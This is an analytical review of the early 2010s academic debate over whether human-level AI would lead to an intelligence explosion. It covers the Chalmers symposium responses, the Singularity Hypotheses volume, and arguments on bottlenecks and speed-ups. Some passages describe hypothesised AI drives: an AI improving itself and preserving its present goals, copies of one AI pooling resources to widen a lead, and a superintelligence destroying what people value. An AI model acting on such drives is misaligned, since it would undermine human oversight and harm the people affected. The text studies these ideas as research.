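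Intelligence took about 80% of the Earth's habitable period to evolve, if the planet would have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion years. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of planets that evolved intelligence would have done so this early, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from Robin Hanson. The share falls to about 1% with 20 steps and about 2 in ten billion with 100, so a history with hundreds of hard steps is very unlikely.

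The formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. Hanson compared the steps to locks that a burglar has to pick within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick looks much like one that would take ten hours, because both were opened within the hour. A step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would therefore fit the record as well as one with odds of 1 in 100. The timing evidence is more useful for locating the hard steps, and suggests with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

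Shulman and Bostrom also examine a more literal version of the argument, in which engineers rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total, about a tenth of them in insects. By their calculation, simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons in a one-year computer run would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Their own figures multiply to about 10³⁴ at the lower end. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a century of progress at the rate they assume, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, would raise that to only about 10³¹.

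Engineers simulating evolution could use much less computation by selecting only for intelligence, since much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it would be enough. The alternative is to treat evolution's success only as a sign that the problem isn't too difficult. But then the argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at solving problems of that kind, and anyone sufficiently confident of that has little need for the evidence from evolution.

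Awret describes Shulman and Bostrom's article as salvaging the evolutionary argument, and they do conclude that selection effects don't cripple it. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption and agreed that the octopus is evidence. Even so, the worry about selection effects was one reason he relied mainly on emulation. Selection effects don't affect emulation because human brains already exist to be copied, however improbable their evolution was.

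This is the most successful objection in the symposium, although much of it is presented as a defence. It shows that we can't simply conclude that people can create intelligence because evolution did. Evolution still provides moderate evidence for that conclusion, but the evidence depends on the details of natural history.

### Shrinking gains and hard problems

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale University, argued against the step from AI+ to AI++. The journal printed a faulty draft of his article because of a misunderstanding with the editors, and he posted a corrected version online.

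McDermott (2012) objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* that a series of machines can keep improving and still approach a limit, if each gain is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must be ahead of its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, δ. This keeps the argument valid, but defining the series this way doesn't make it any more likely that engineers, human or artificial, can build one. Chalmers accepted that a critic could still reject the premise that each machine can create the next, and McDermott's objection is better understood as a reason to reject it.

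McDermott also argued that no method of making AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, where a small, finite extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods, so no single method has to be extendible without limit. This is a good answer to the objection as McDermott put it, but it depends on new methods arriving quickly enough to replace exhausted ones.

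In a separate report, McDermott (2012) gave a more technical version of the objection, claiming in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose you have a list of 60 numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly 1,000. Checking one selection takes a few additions, but there are 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, selections to try, and every ten extra numbers multiply that by 1,024. Faster methods exist, but none is known to be fast for every list. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.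 Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different.

The theorem depends on McDermott's definition of an extendible method. Each round of improvement must yield a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must increase from round to round. If the rounds were quick, someone with a large problem could improve the program enough times and then run it, which would make NP-complete problems easy.

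Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P and NP are probably different but denied that this matters. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and humans can't solve every large NP-complete problem quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that he had sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it. Chalmers's point about finite extension leads to the same conclusion, so the objection fails. A weaker version might still be worth pursuing, because progress could slow down if finding each improvement takes much more searching than the last, even though no theorem shows that an explosion is impossible.

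Chalmers also illustrated his fallback position that great speed could partly make up for a ceiling on intelligence. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as people are above mice. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so even a team of several hundred AI systems would have to think about 158 million times as fast as the physicists did. That speed would shorten only the thinking, since the project also needed enormous factories to produce its uranium and plutonium.

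### Machines beyond computers

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord thought computability theory refuted the argument. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a super-Turing machine is a hypothetical device that can solve problems no ordinary program can. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord mainly argued that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argued that humans are super-Turing systems while AI is not, in which case AI would never reach even the human level.

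Bringsjord's main argument works only if AI++ has to be super-Turing, and Chalmers saw no reason to think it does. If human minds are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to believe that Einstein is near the top of that level. People also don't usually mean that something can compute more functions when they call it more intelligent. A pocket calculator with unlimited memory and the right program would be in the same computational class as any other computer.

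Even if super-Turing machines were possible, the theory wouldn't prevent an ordinary AI from building one. It limits only what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. An AI that could manipulate physical objects might assemble a device that exploited some noncomputable process in nature, just as a person might. If humans rely on such a process, engineers could exploit it too, as Chalmers had already argued in reply to Penrose. Chalmers also doubted that humans are super-Turing, and had rejected the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord had used elsewhere. His replies are convincing, and Bringsjord's objection is the clearest failure in the symposium.

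### Growth without AI

Hanson, an economist, thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy had also been growing. He argued that, given enough time, these trends alone would lead to AI++ levels of intelligence.

Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the time limit. At three points a decade, three centuries would add 90 points. On the usual scale, where 100 is average and the standard deviation is 15, a score of 190 is six standard deviations above the mean, a level reached by about one person in a billion. The gain would bring the average person to roughly the level of the most intelligent people now alive, which is close to AI+ but far from AI++. The extrapolation is also generous, because nobody knows whether such a rise in test scores would mean a corresponding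 rise in intelligence.

Culture and economic growth are more promising, because a community can achieve things that no individual could. Hanson observed that humanity's collective abilities had increased over the last 100,000 years by something like the difference between a mouse and a human. He expected faster growth to produce a similar increase within centuries, but Chalmers found no argument for such an enormous acceleration.

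In earlier work that other contributors cited, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another change of that size could bring doublings every month or even every week. But Hanson expected intelligent machines to cause it, so this acceleration can't show that AI++ would arrive without them, and Chalmers's reply stands. Awret reports that Hanson also preferred to track collective achievements rather than the intelligence of individual systems. Hanson has a point there, and nothing in Chalmers's premises requires that a single machine's intelligence change the world.

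### Speed, intelligence and the observer

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's 2010 paper but thought it had left open what it would mean for intelligence to explode. To find out, he imagined a society of software minds running on ever more powerful computers, and asked what those minds and the biological people outside would notice.

If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, nothing changes for the minds except that the outside world appears to slow down. If it is used to create more minds of the same kind, each is as intelligent as before. The whole society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and how good it is.

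If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation but receive fewer observations per hour of thought, so their decisions are better reasoned but less well informed. For a mind running a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-hour experiment would seem to last almost six weeks. Hutter suspected there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information, however long they think.

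Hutter argued that people outside an intelligence explosion could not follow it to its end. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. Outsiders could record what happened and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. In an "outward" explosion, more and more matter becomes computers. Outsiders would have to compete with superior minds for resources, and Hutter thought they could probably only flee, and only for a short time.

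Chalmers was more inclined to think that both groups would notice. Even an inward explosion would probably affect the world outside, and the software minds would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with. Better algorithms would also change how they thought, not just how fast. *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog, cites two precedents: change was faster inside farming societies than among the foragers outside them, and faster inside industrial cities than among farmers. In any case, Hutter's analysis doesn't count against the premises, which don't require anyone to observe the explosion, and an explosion can be dangerous even if nobody outside understands it.

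His discussion of limits bears more directly on the argument. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages an agent's expected performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and scores it from zero to one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power, has the highest score. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit on this scale, which real machines can approach but never reach.

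Hutter used chess to show that an upper limit on intelligence may not rule out an explosion, because the result can depend on how intelligence is measured. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence I of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. Its intelligence then approaches 1 without any explosion. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. Hutter found the original scale more natural for chess, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

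On a scale with a ceiling of 1, the hundredfold increase in Chalmers's argument is impossible only if humans already score above 0.01. Hutter doubted that people are near the top but couldn't rule it out. He also suggested that a tiny advantage near the ceiling might decide which agents survive, as a split second decides a race, so a small difference in score could have very large effects. The objection therefore doesn't refute the third premise, though the answer again depends on the choice of scale.

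Hutter also thought an explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. Forethought's more recent models of a software intelligence explosion start from the possibility that better algorithms could produce one without more computing power.

Chalmers agreed with Hutter that it is hard to separate speed from intelligence, and suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which one counts as intelligence. Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, set a strict rule in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), counting a system as AI+ only if people couldn't get the same result by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. By this rule, the team that completes a Manhattan Project in a second might not be AI+.

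### Support from other directions

Jürgen Schmidhuber was one of two contributors who gave their own reasons for thinking a singularity was likely. He urged philosophers to discuss the subject less abstractly, arguing that his Gödel machines were already well on the way to self-improving intelligence. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the change will help it achieve its goals. The design avoids harmful changes in principle, but it is extremely difficult to prove that a change to a complicated program will be useful in a complicated world. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess Schmidhuber's claim fully, but he advised caution about bold claims from researchers promoting their own frameworks and noted that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. He asked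 for evidence that a version capable of starting an explosion could be practical within a century.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. In his view the universe must eventually collapse, only intelligent beings can steer the collapse as physics requires, and carbon-based life couldn't survive long enough to do it. Chalmers expected most physicists to dispute the early steps. He also noticed that the conclusion doesn't follow from the later ones, since Tipler hadn't ruled out that machines no more intelligent than people could steer the collapse.

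Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, thought that Chalmers's argument proved both too much and too little. He argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulations created by superintelligent beings. Those beings would probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientific simulations often do, and would pose little danger to their makers. He added that even if Prinz were right, the objection would be a defeater, which the argument's conclusion already allows for.

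Ben Goertzel proposed creating a defeater on purpose. His "AI Nanny" would be a mildly superhuman system that watched for attempts to build anything more intelligent and stopped them until people understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so someone would probably build a more intelligent ordinary AI before the nanny was ready.

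### The missing debate

One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from outside the symposium, from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. The teacher suggested that Good's reasoning should also apply to teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

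Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so something in the reasoning must fail. Chalmers suggested that we may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limited capacity of the human brain may also make the gains shrink. A defender of Good's argument can reply that engineers can redesign an AI, while teachers have to work with their pupils' existing brains. That difference is real, but it removes only one reason to expect the gains to shrink and doesn't show that they will continue.

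The proportionality thesis is supposed to answer this question, and Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it and on how possible minds are arranged in what he called intelligence space. His complaint is slightly unfair, since McDermott's shrinking series is a way of denying the thesis, and according to Awret, Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. But Chalmers had no decisive argument for the thesis himself, and the symposium added little to what he had said about it in 2010. Yudkowsky took up the question of returns in 2013, and in a working paper of November 2022 Thorstad's main objection to the whole hypothesis was that it relies on implausible assumptions about growth.

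## The 2012 volume Singularity Hypotheses and its case for an explosion

The symposium's contributors were responding to Chalmers, and more than half wrote mainly about something other than whether an explosion would happen. *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published the same year, had a broader scope, and two of its chapters argue directly that an explosion will probably follow human-level AI.

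The computer scientist Amnon Eden edited the volume with the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They thought that before scientists could accept any version of the singularity hypothesis, someone had to restate it as a coherent conjecture that evidence could refute. They asked contributors fifteen questions, including what exactly the hypothesis claims, what would refute it and what conditions an intelligence explosion needs.

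The book has an overview followed by nineteen chapters in four parts. Part I has four chapters by people who think machine superintelligence is probable. Part II has five chapters about what such machines might value and how to make them safe. Part III covers enhanced humans and emulated brains. Part IV, headed "Skepticism", has six chapters, including the AAAI panel's report and Modis's argument about S-curves.

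The editors also printed 21 short comments, which follow 17 of the 19 chapters. Many are by people who disagree with the chapter. Kurzweil, for example, answers Modis, who had criticised his forecasts. Nine comments are in the sceptical part, and people sympathetic to the idea of a singularity wrote seven of those. Vinge wrote three.

### From abstract to chapter

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Salamon, is the fuller of the two arguments for an explosion. It began as the 2011 extended abstract in which Salamon, writing with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, discussed the software bottleneck.

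In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom opened with earlier changes in the pace of growth. A few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to increase production enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, the same increase took two centuries. The modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

These figures make the acceleration look greater than it was, because they measure how long a fixed amount of growth took. At a constant 1% a year, an economy that is a million times larger adds the same amount in a millionth of the time. But Salamon and Bostrom concluded only that innovation need not continue at its present pace once machines can do it.

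They then gave four reasons to expect a fast transition. People can move software to faster hardware, copy it, and edit and test it quickly, and an AI that is better at AI design than its programmers can improve its own ability to design AI. They thought that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was "comparatively small, although non-negligible".

By 2012 Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as co-author, though he and Salamon thanked Bostrom for his comments on the chapter. They left out the history of economic growth and added a long discussion of when human-level AI might arrive. They also expanded the first three reasons into a list of seven advantages machines would have over people. They were more cautious about speed, still writing that an explosion might follow "fairly rapidly" but declining to enter what they described as considerable debate about how fast it would be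 and whether it would produce one dominant machine or several.

### Many paths to one outcome

Muehlhauser and Salamon had a good reason to avoid telling a detailed story about the future. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The opposite is true of an outcome that can come about in several ways. If there are five independent paths, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

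1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Muehlhauser and Salamon think an intelligence explosion, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, could come about by several different paths. They cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the finding that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are.

The strategy works only if the paths can fail separately. This is plausible for the arrival of human-level AI, since researchers might manage to emulate a brain even if nobody could invent intelligence from scratch. It is less plausible for the predicted explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe several ways it might happen. A program could edit its own code, design a separate successor, or work with other AIs, including emulations, on the next generation. But all of these require each improvement to make further large improvements possible. If there is a 50% chance that this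 condition holds, the chance of an explosion can't exceed 50%, however many paths there are.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Unlike Chalmers, who had left intelligence to intuitive judgement, Muehlhauser and Salamon define it. They start from Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals, which they call optimization power. They then consider two agents that achieve equally much, one of which needs far more time and computation. The other seems more intelligent, so they follow Yudkowsky in dividing by the cost:

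intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

This definition doesn't mention consciousness or any specifically human ability. They point out that a chess program pursues a goal successfully without being conscious, and that a more general machine could reshape the world without being conscious either. The definition does require generality, so it excludes IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would be helpless if someone dropped it in a pond or asked it to do original science.

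Because this definition divides by resources, a machine that achieves a thousand times as much as a person but uses ten thousand times the resources would count as only a tenth as intelligent, even though it would be far more powerful. Muehlhauser and Salamon accept in a footnote that extra computing power gives a machine more optimization power but not more intelligence. Yet they list extra computing power first among the advantages that might make AIs "vastly more intelligent" than people. Most of their argument is about optimization power, which is also what would make a machine dangerous or useful.

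The formula also needs a unit of optimization power, and no such unit exists. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" calls its definition a useful starting point and suggests that a better one would specify a standard set of environments and a penalty for using resources.

### Seven advantages of machines

The list draws on Legg's doctoral thesis and on Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Many of the advantages belong only to machines, so Muehlhauser and Salamon focus on AI rather than on enhancing the human brain.

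Muehlhauser and Salamon first argue that a machine could be much larger than a brain. The human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, and evolution couldn't easily add more because of limits on head size and the body's energy supply, while a computer could fill a warehouse. To give a rough idea of what more computing power might do, they note that human brains are about 3.5 times as large as chimpanzee brains, and that brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.35 among humans. That correlation means brain size accounts for about 12% of the variation in IQ, and elephants have larger brains than people. The evidence therefore suggests that size helps when the design can use it, and they say that programmers would have to change an AI's algorithms before extra hardware was of much use.

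Speed is a simpler advantage. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres a second or less, and light is about four million times as fast. People can't replace their nerves, but they can move a program to a faster computer.

A related advantage is serial depth, the number of steps a system can take one after another in a given time. Neurons are so slow that, according to a 1982 estimate, the brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence. For example, if each step takes five milliseconds, 100 steps take half a second. The brain compensates by doing a great many things at once, but for many problems, the best parallel method uses far more computation than the best sequential one. A computer can use either, so it might handle some tasks more efficiently than any brain.

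Copying is probably the most important advantage. Steve Rayhawk, a colleague of Muehlhauser and Salamon, described AI as "instant intelligence; just add hardware!" People would need years of research to create the first AI, but could make the second by copying a file, and the copy would have all the original's memories and skills. If one AI learned to earn 10% more per dollar of rented hardware than the others, its owners could replace all the others with copies of it. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare this with the pharmacy chain CVS, which could improve its prescription-ordering system and then install the improvement in more than 4,000 shops. They note that an AI that depended on quantum computing might be impossible to copy exactly, because the laws of physics forbid perfect copies of an unknown quantum state.

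Software is also easy to edit. An experimenter could change the excitability of some of an emulation's neurons, raise its simulated glucose level or add fast connections between distant regions, and see whether it performed better. To show that such changes might help, Muehlhauser and Salamon say that magnetic stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex can improve working memory. The study they cite was about direct-current stimulation, as its title makes clear, but either method would show that altering the activity of neurons can have this effect. Editing matters for Chalmers's second premise, which requires some way to get from an emulation to AI+. But improving working memory in one experiment falls far short of providing a method for producing minds above the human level.

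Muehlhauser and Salamon next discuss coordination among copies with the same goals, a group they call a "copy clan". A person paid a hundred times as much can't work a hundred times as many hours, but a clan could get more done by spending the money on hardware for more copies, provided the work could be split into separate parts. It could also invest the profits in better AI, so that an early lead would grow. This assumes that copies share goals, which isn't guaranteed, since copies of someone who wants to be rich might each want the money for themselves.

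The last advantage is rationality. People have inconsistent goals and often fail to carry out their own plans, whereas an AI could follow the best plan it knew of, however tedious. Muehlhauser and Salamon support this by noting that AI researchers already design programs as rational agents, using probability theory and expected utility. This is evidence of what researchers aim for, but it doesn't show that a general AI would be good at acting rationally, because choosing the best action in a complicated world can take an enormous amount of computation.

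These advantages are a good reason to think that a human-level AI would soon accomplish more than humans can, because people could make it faster and copy it even if nobody improved its design. The advantages are weaker evidence that each generation of AI would design a much better one, which Good's argument requires. Muehlhauser and Salamon refer readers to Chalmers for the details of that process and add no evidence for the proportionality thesis.

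They do add an argument about motives, which Chalmers had thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion. Whatever an AI's final goals are, becoming more intelligent would help it achieve them, so it would have a reason to improve itself. They take this argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. By the same argument, an AI would also have a reason to preserve its present goals. If it couldn't be sure a more intelligent successor would share those goals, it might decide not to build one, so the two motives can conflict.

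### The last few per cent

A footnote in the chapter cites Hanson and gives a reason why progress might speed up suddenly. Until an AI can do all the work of designing AI, people have to do some of it at human speed, which limits the overall pace.

Let f be the fraction of the original working time that AI can take over. If it does its share in no time at all, the project takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so it goes faster by a factor of

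1 / (1 − f).

Moving from 50% to 51% automation raises the speed-up only from 2 to about 2.04, while moving from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. At 100%, human work no longer limits the speed-up.

An actual AI would take some time over its share. If it works s times as fast as people do, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI takes no time | If AI is 1,000 times as fast as people | If AI is 10 times as fast |
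|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 98% | 50 | 48 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 1,000 | 10 |

The last few per cent produce most of the acceleration when the AI is very fast, but make little difference when it is only ten times as fast as people.

The calculation doesn't show how long it would take to get from 98% to 100%. The tasks that people automate last may be the hardest, so the speed-up could still be gradual. Some of the remaining time may also not be due to human slowness. If 1% of a project's time is spent waiting for a factory or an experiment, and nobody can shorten the wait, the project can never go more than 100 times as fast.

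### The danger, and Hanson's comment

Muehlhauser and Salamon think a superintelligent machine might destroy what people value, even without hostility towards them, because it had other uses for the same resources. They therefore want researchers to work out how to give an AI safe and stable goals before anyone builds one that can improve itself, and they recommend prioritizing safety work over work that makes AI more capable. They also expect that an AI with the right goals could do enormous good, since enough intelligence could solve problems such as how to cure cancer.

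In his printed comment on the chapter, Hanson argues that its authors have mistaken an old problem for a new one, though he disputes none of their evidence for an explosion. He says that humanity's power has grown at an accelerating rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster when power has grown faster. As long as lifespans don't shrink, people will therefore see more change during their lives and have more reason to dislike the values of younger and more powerful generations. To make the point, Hanson quotes the authors' warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI", and says it doesn't matter much whether those descendants are "machines or biological meat".

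Hanson calls people who would hold back progress until they could control the values of their descendants "value totalitarians", by analogy with governments that sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He doubts their plan could work. It would require AI with a transparent design to come early and be efficient, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to stop the others. He is wary of the concentration of power this would take, but concedes that the idea is worth considering as one option.

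Hanson seems to have quoted from an earlier draft. According to the passage he quotes, people would have nothing to offer the machines that the machines couldn't produce better themselves. The printed chapter instead compares people to chimpanzees and dolphins, which can't negotiate with humans.

In a footnote to the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon reply to a similar argument that Hanson had made in the symposium. They point out that earlier conflicts between generations never threatened to extinguish the whole species. Another difference, relevant to Hanson's substitution of words, is that children usually want similar things to their parents, because they inherit the same kind of brain and grow up in a related culture. Salamon and Bostrom had warned that the first AI to improve itself might have goals that were "somewhat haphazard". Hanson is right that values have always drifted, but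 that is hardly reassuring if the next generation starts with values that nobody chose. His worry about who would hold the power to choose them is harder to dismiss.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

In the other chapter, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel assume that human-level AI exists and ask what could prevent an intelligence explosion. They took their list of obstacles from Anders Sandberg. After a workshop where some people had seemed very confident about how fast AI would improve itself, Sandberg asked an email list what the main limit would be and suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, the need to gather empirical information, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light.

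*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), the online version of Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, promised a "clear refutation" of the case against an explosion. The version in the book promises a "clear counterargument" instead.

They require the first AI to be able to understand its own design. An AI that could do housework but not research would not speed up progress. They say the explosion starts when a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They count it as an explosion if intelligence then rises to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. At 1,000 times, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That figure is slightly optimistic, since Einstein took about nine years, which would be just over three days at that speed.

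Loosemore and Goertzel would accept a thousandfold rise that took as long as a century. They imagine that the first doubling might take two months or five years, depending on how expensive the hardware is and how its owners behave. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so if they all lasted as long as the first, it would take 20 months or 50 years. Accepting a century makes their conclusion easier to defend, but a century is longer than the "decades" that Chalmers allowed.

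Money is the easiest obstacle to deal with and hardware is nearly as easy, and neither answer depends on an unusual assumption about intelligence. Once somebody had demonstrated a working AI of this kind, companies would want it and governments would fear falling behind a rival, so investment would follow whatever the state of the economy. If the first AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of copies in a couple of years, but not a million, so the explosion would start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper.

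Experiments are a more serious problem. An AI designing faster chips would have to test them, and some tests take time however clever the experimenter is. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that nobody can tell in advance how much of the waiting is avoidable. For example, a chip researcher who now waits for a silicon crystal to grow might find a tiny experiment that gives the same answer sooner.

They also argue more generally that science has not yet reached the limit set by the speed of experiments. Research laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits on talent and experimental speed at the same time, and more scientists would presumably find faster ways to do experiments.

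This is a good argument that the limit isn't here yet, but it doesn't show that the limit is a thousand times further on. For research to go 1,000 times as fast, unavoidable waiting can take up no more than a thousandth of the original time, or less than nine hours in a project that used to last a year. Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede this. They say that an AI at 1,000 times the human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but they assume that the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant limit within that range.

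Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an AI which found its own code too complicated could leave it alone and build faster hardware. They also expect an AI to be better placed than a person to work on software, because it could connect directly to programming tools, but they don't think their argument needs this, since it can rely on speed alone. Relying on speed changes the conclusion, because in Chalmers's terms an AI that only changed its hardware would produce a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel count both as intelligence explosions, arguing that even ordinary human thought would achieve more at a thousand times the speed.

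Loosemore and Goertzel rely on speed again when they discuss bandwidth. Separate AIs could divide the research between them, so they would rarely have to wait for each other. Connections inside a single AI could be more of a problem. If every item in its working memory had to connect to every other, doubling the number of items would roughly quadruple the connections, and the AI might be unable to hold much more in mind than a person can. But Loosemore and Goertzel think it could still run much faster, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronic parts are far quicker. They think the speed of light also leaves room for a much faster AI, and regard a thousandfold improvement over nerve signals as a conservative estimate.

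This reasoning applies to an AI that needs no more signals per second than a brain does, but the first human-level AI might need more. Its designers would already be using electronic chips, and if their methods were less efficient than the brain's, the AI might need all of the chips' speed just to keep up with a person. It would then have room for much less than a thousandfold improvement. The slowness of neurons shows that faster thought is possible, but not that the first human-level AI could take advantage of it.

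In the online version, they also consider whether human intelligence depends on quantum computing. They see no evidence that it does, and think that even if it did, engineers would need only a little longer to develop suitable hardware.

Sandberg had said that many more factors could go on his list. Loosemore and Goertzel never discuss one of these, the possibility that each improvement in design makes the next one smaller. They come closest when they remark that deeper thought, unlike faster thought, may have fundamental limits that nobody understands. Peter Bishop wrote the printed comment on the chapter.

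### The charge of faith

Some critics faulted the people who believed in a singularity. Eden and colleagues mention the joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the nerds" and include two chapters that develop the accusation. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing mainly about Kurzweil, treats the belief as a form of millenarianism, the expectation that a sudden transformation will bring in a perfect age. Selmer Bringsjord, who had also contributed to the symposium, wrote the other chapter with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. They compare believers in the singularity to fideists, Christians who hold that faith needs no evidence or reason. Vinge and Michael Anissimov each published a reply to their chapter.

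Bringsjord and his co-authors repeat the charge more clearly in a comment on Schmidhuber's chapter. Schmidhuber had found a pattern in the dates of past breakthroughs and suggested that history might converge around 2040. They object that he chose the breakthroughs to suit his own kind of AI. They also deny that faster computers will bring human-level AI, because the hard part is finding the right programs. They say nobody had made progress on getting a machine to write a program from a description of what it should do. Schmidhuber's neural networks had won prizes for recognising handwriting, but Bringsjord and his co-authors thought these prizes had nothing to do with consciousness, free will or language. They argue that "humans are propositional", meaning that people reason with statements, and they consider Watson the most promising AI of the new millennium.

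Bringsjord and his co-authors' complaint about the choice of breakthroughs is fair, since anybody free to select the events can find a pattern in them. Their point about hardware is also sound, but Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon had already made it. Their judgement of neural networks has aged badly. They said they would take notice when a machine could debate them in real time without talking nonsense. Neural networks, not systems like Watson, have since produced programs that converse on almost any subject and write working code from a description in English. The code doesn't usually come with the proof of correctness they had also asked for.

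The religious comparison has some historical basis. In their overview, Eden and colleagues trace the more religious side of Kurzweil's thought to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution was heading for a "critical point" at which intelligence would spread through the universe. But a belief can have religious ancestors and still be true, and Good's argument does not draw on Teilhard. Someone who offers reasons and invites criticism is not a fideist, even if the reasons are poor.

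The accusation is more reasonable when people are surer than their evidence allows. Muehlhauser and Salamon claim only a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, a fairly cautious claim about a process whose returns nobody had measured. Loosemore and Goertzel warn readers against conclusions that seem too firm, but they end the online version by saying that the step from a human-level AI that understands itself to an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt", although they haven't considered whether the gains would shrink.

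## Algorithms and data as evidence, 2012–2013

Most of these writers thought software was the bottleneck, so their case for human-level AI depended on how quickly people could improve the software. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" covers this only briefly. Muehlhauser and Salamon list several things that could speed up AI, and they give a few sentences each to the three that concern methods: better algorithms, larger datasets, and new findings from psychology and neuroscience.

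### Deep Blue and Deep Junior

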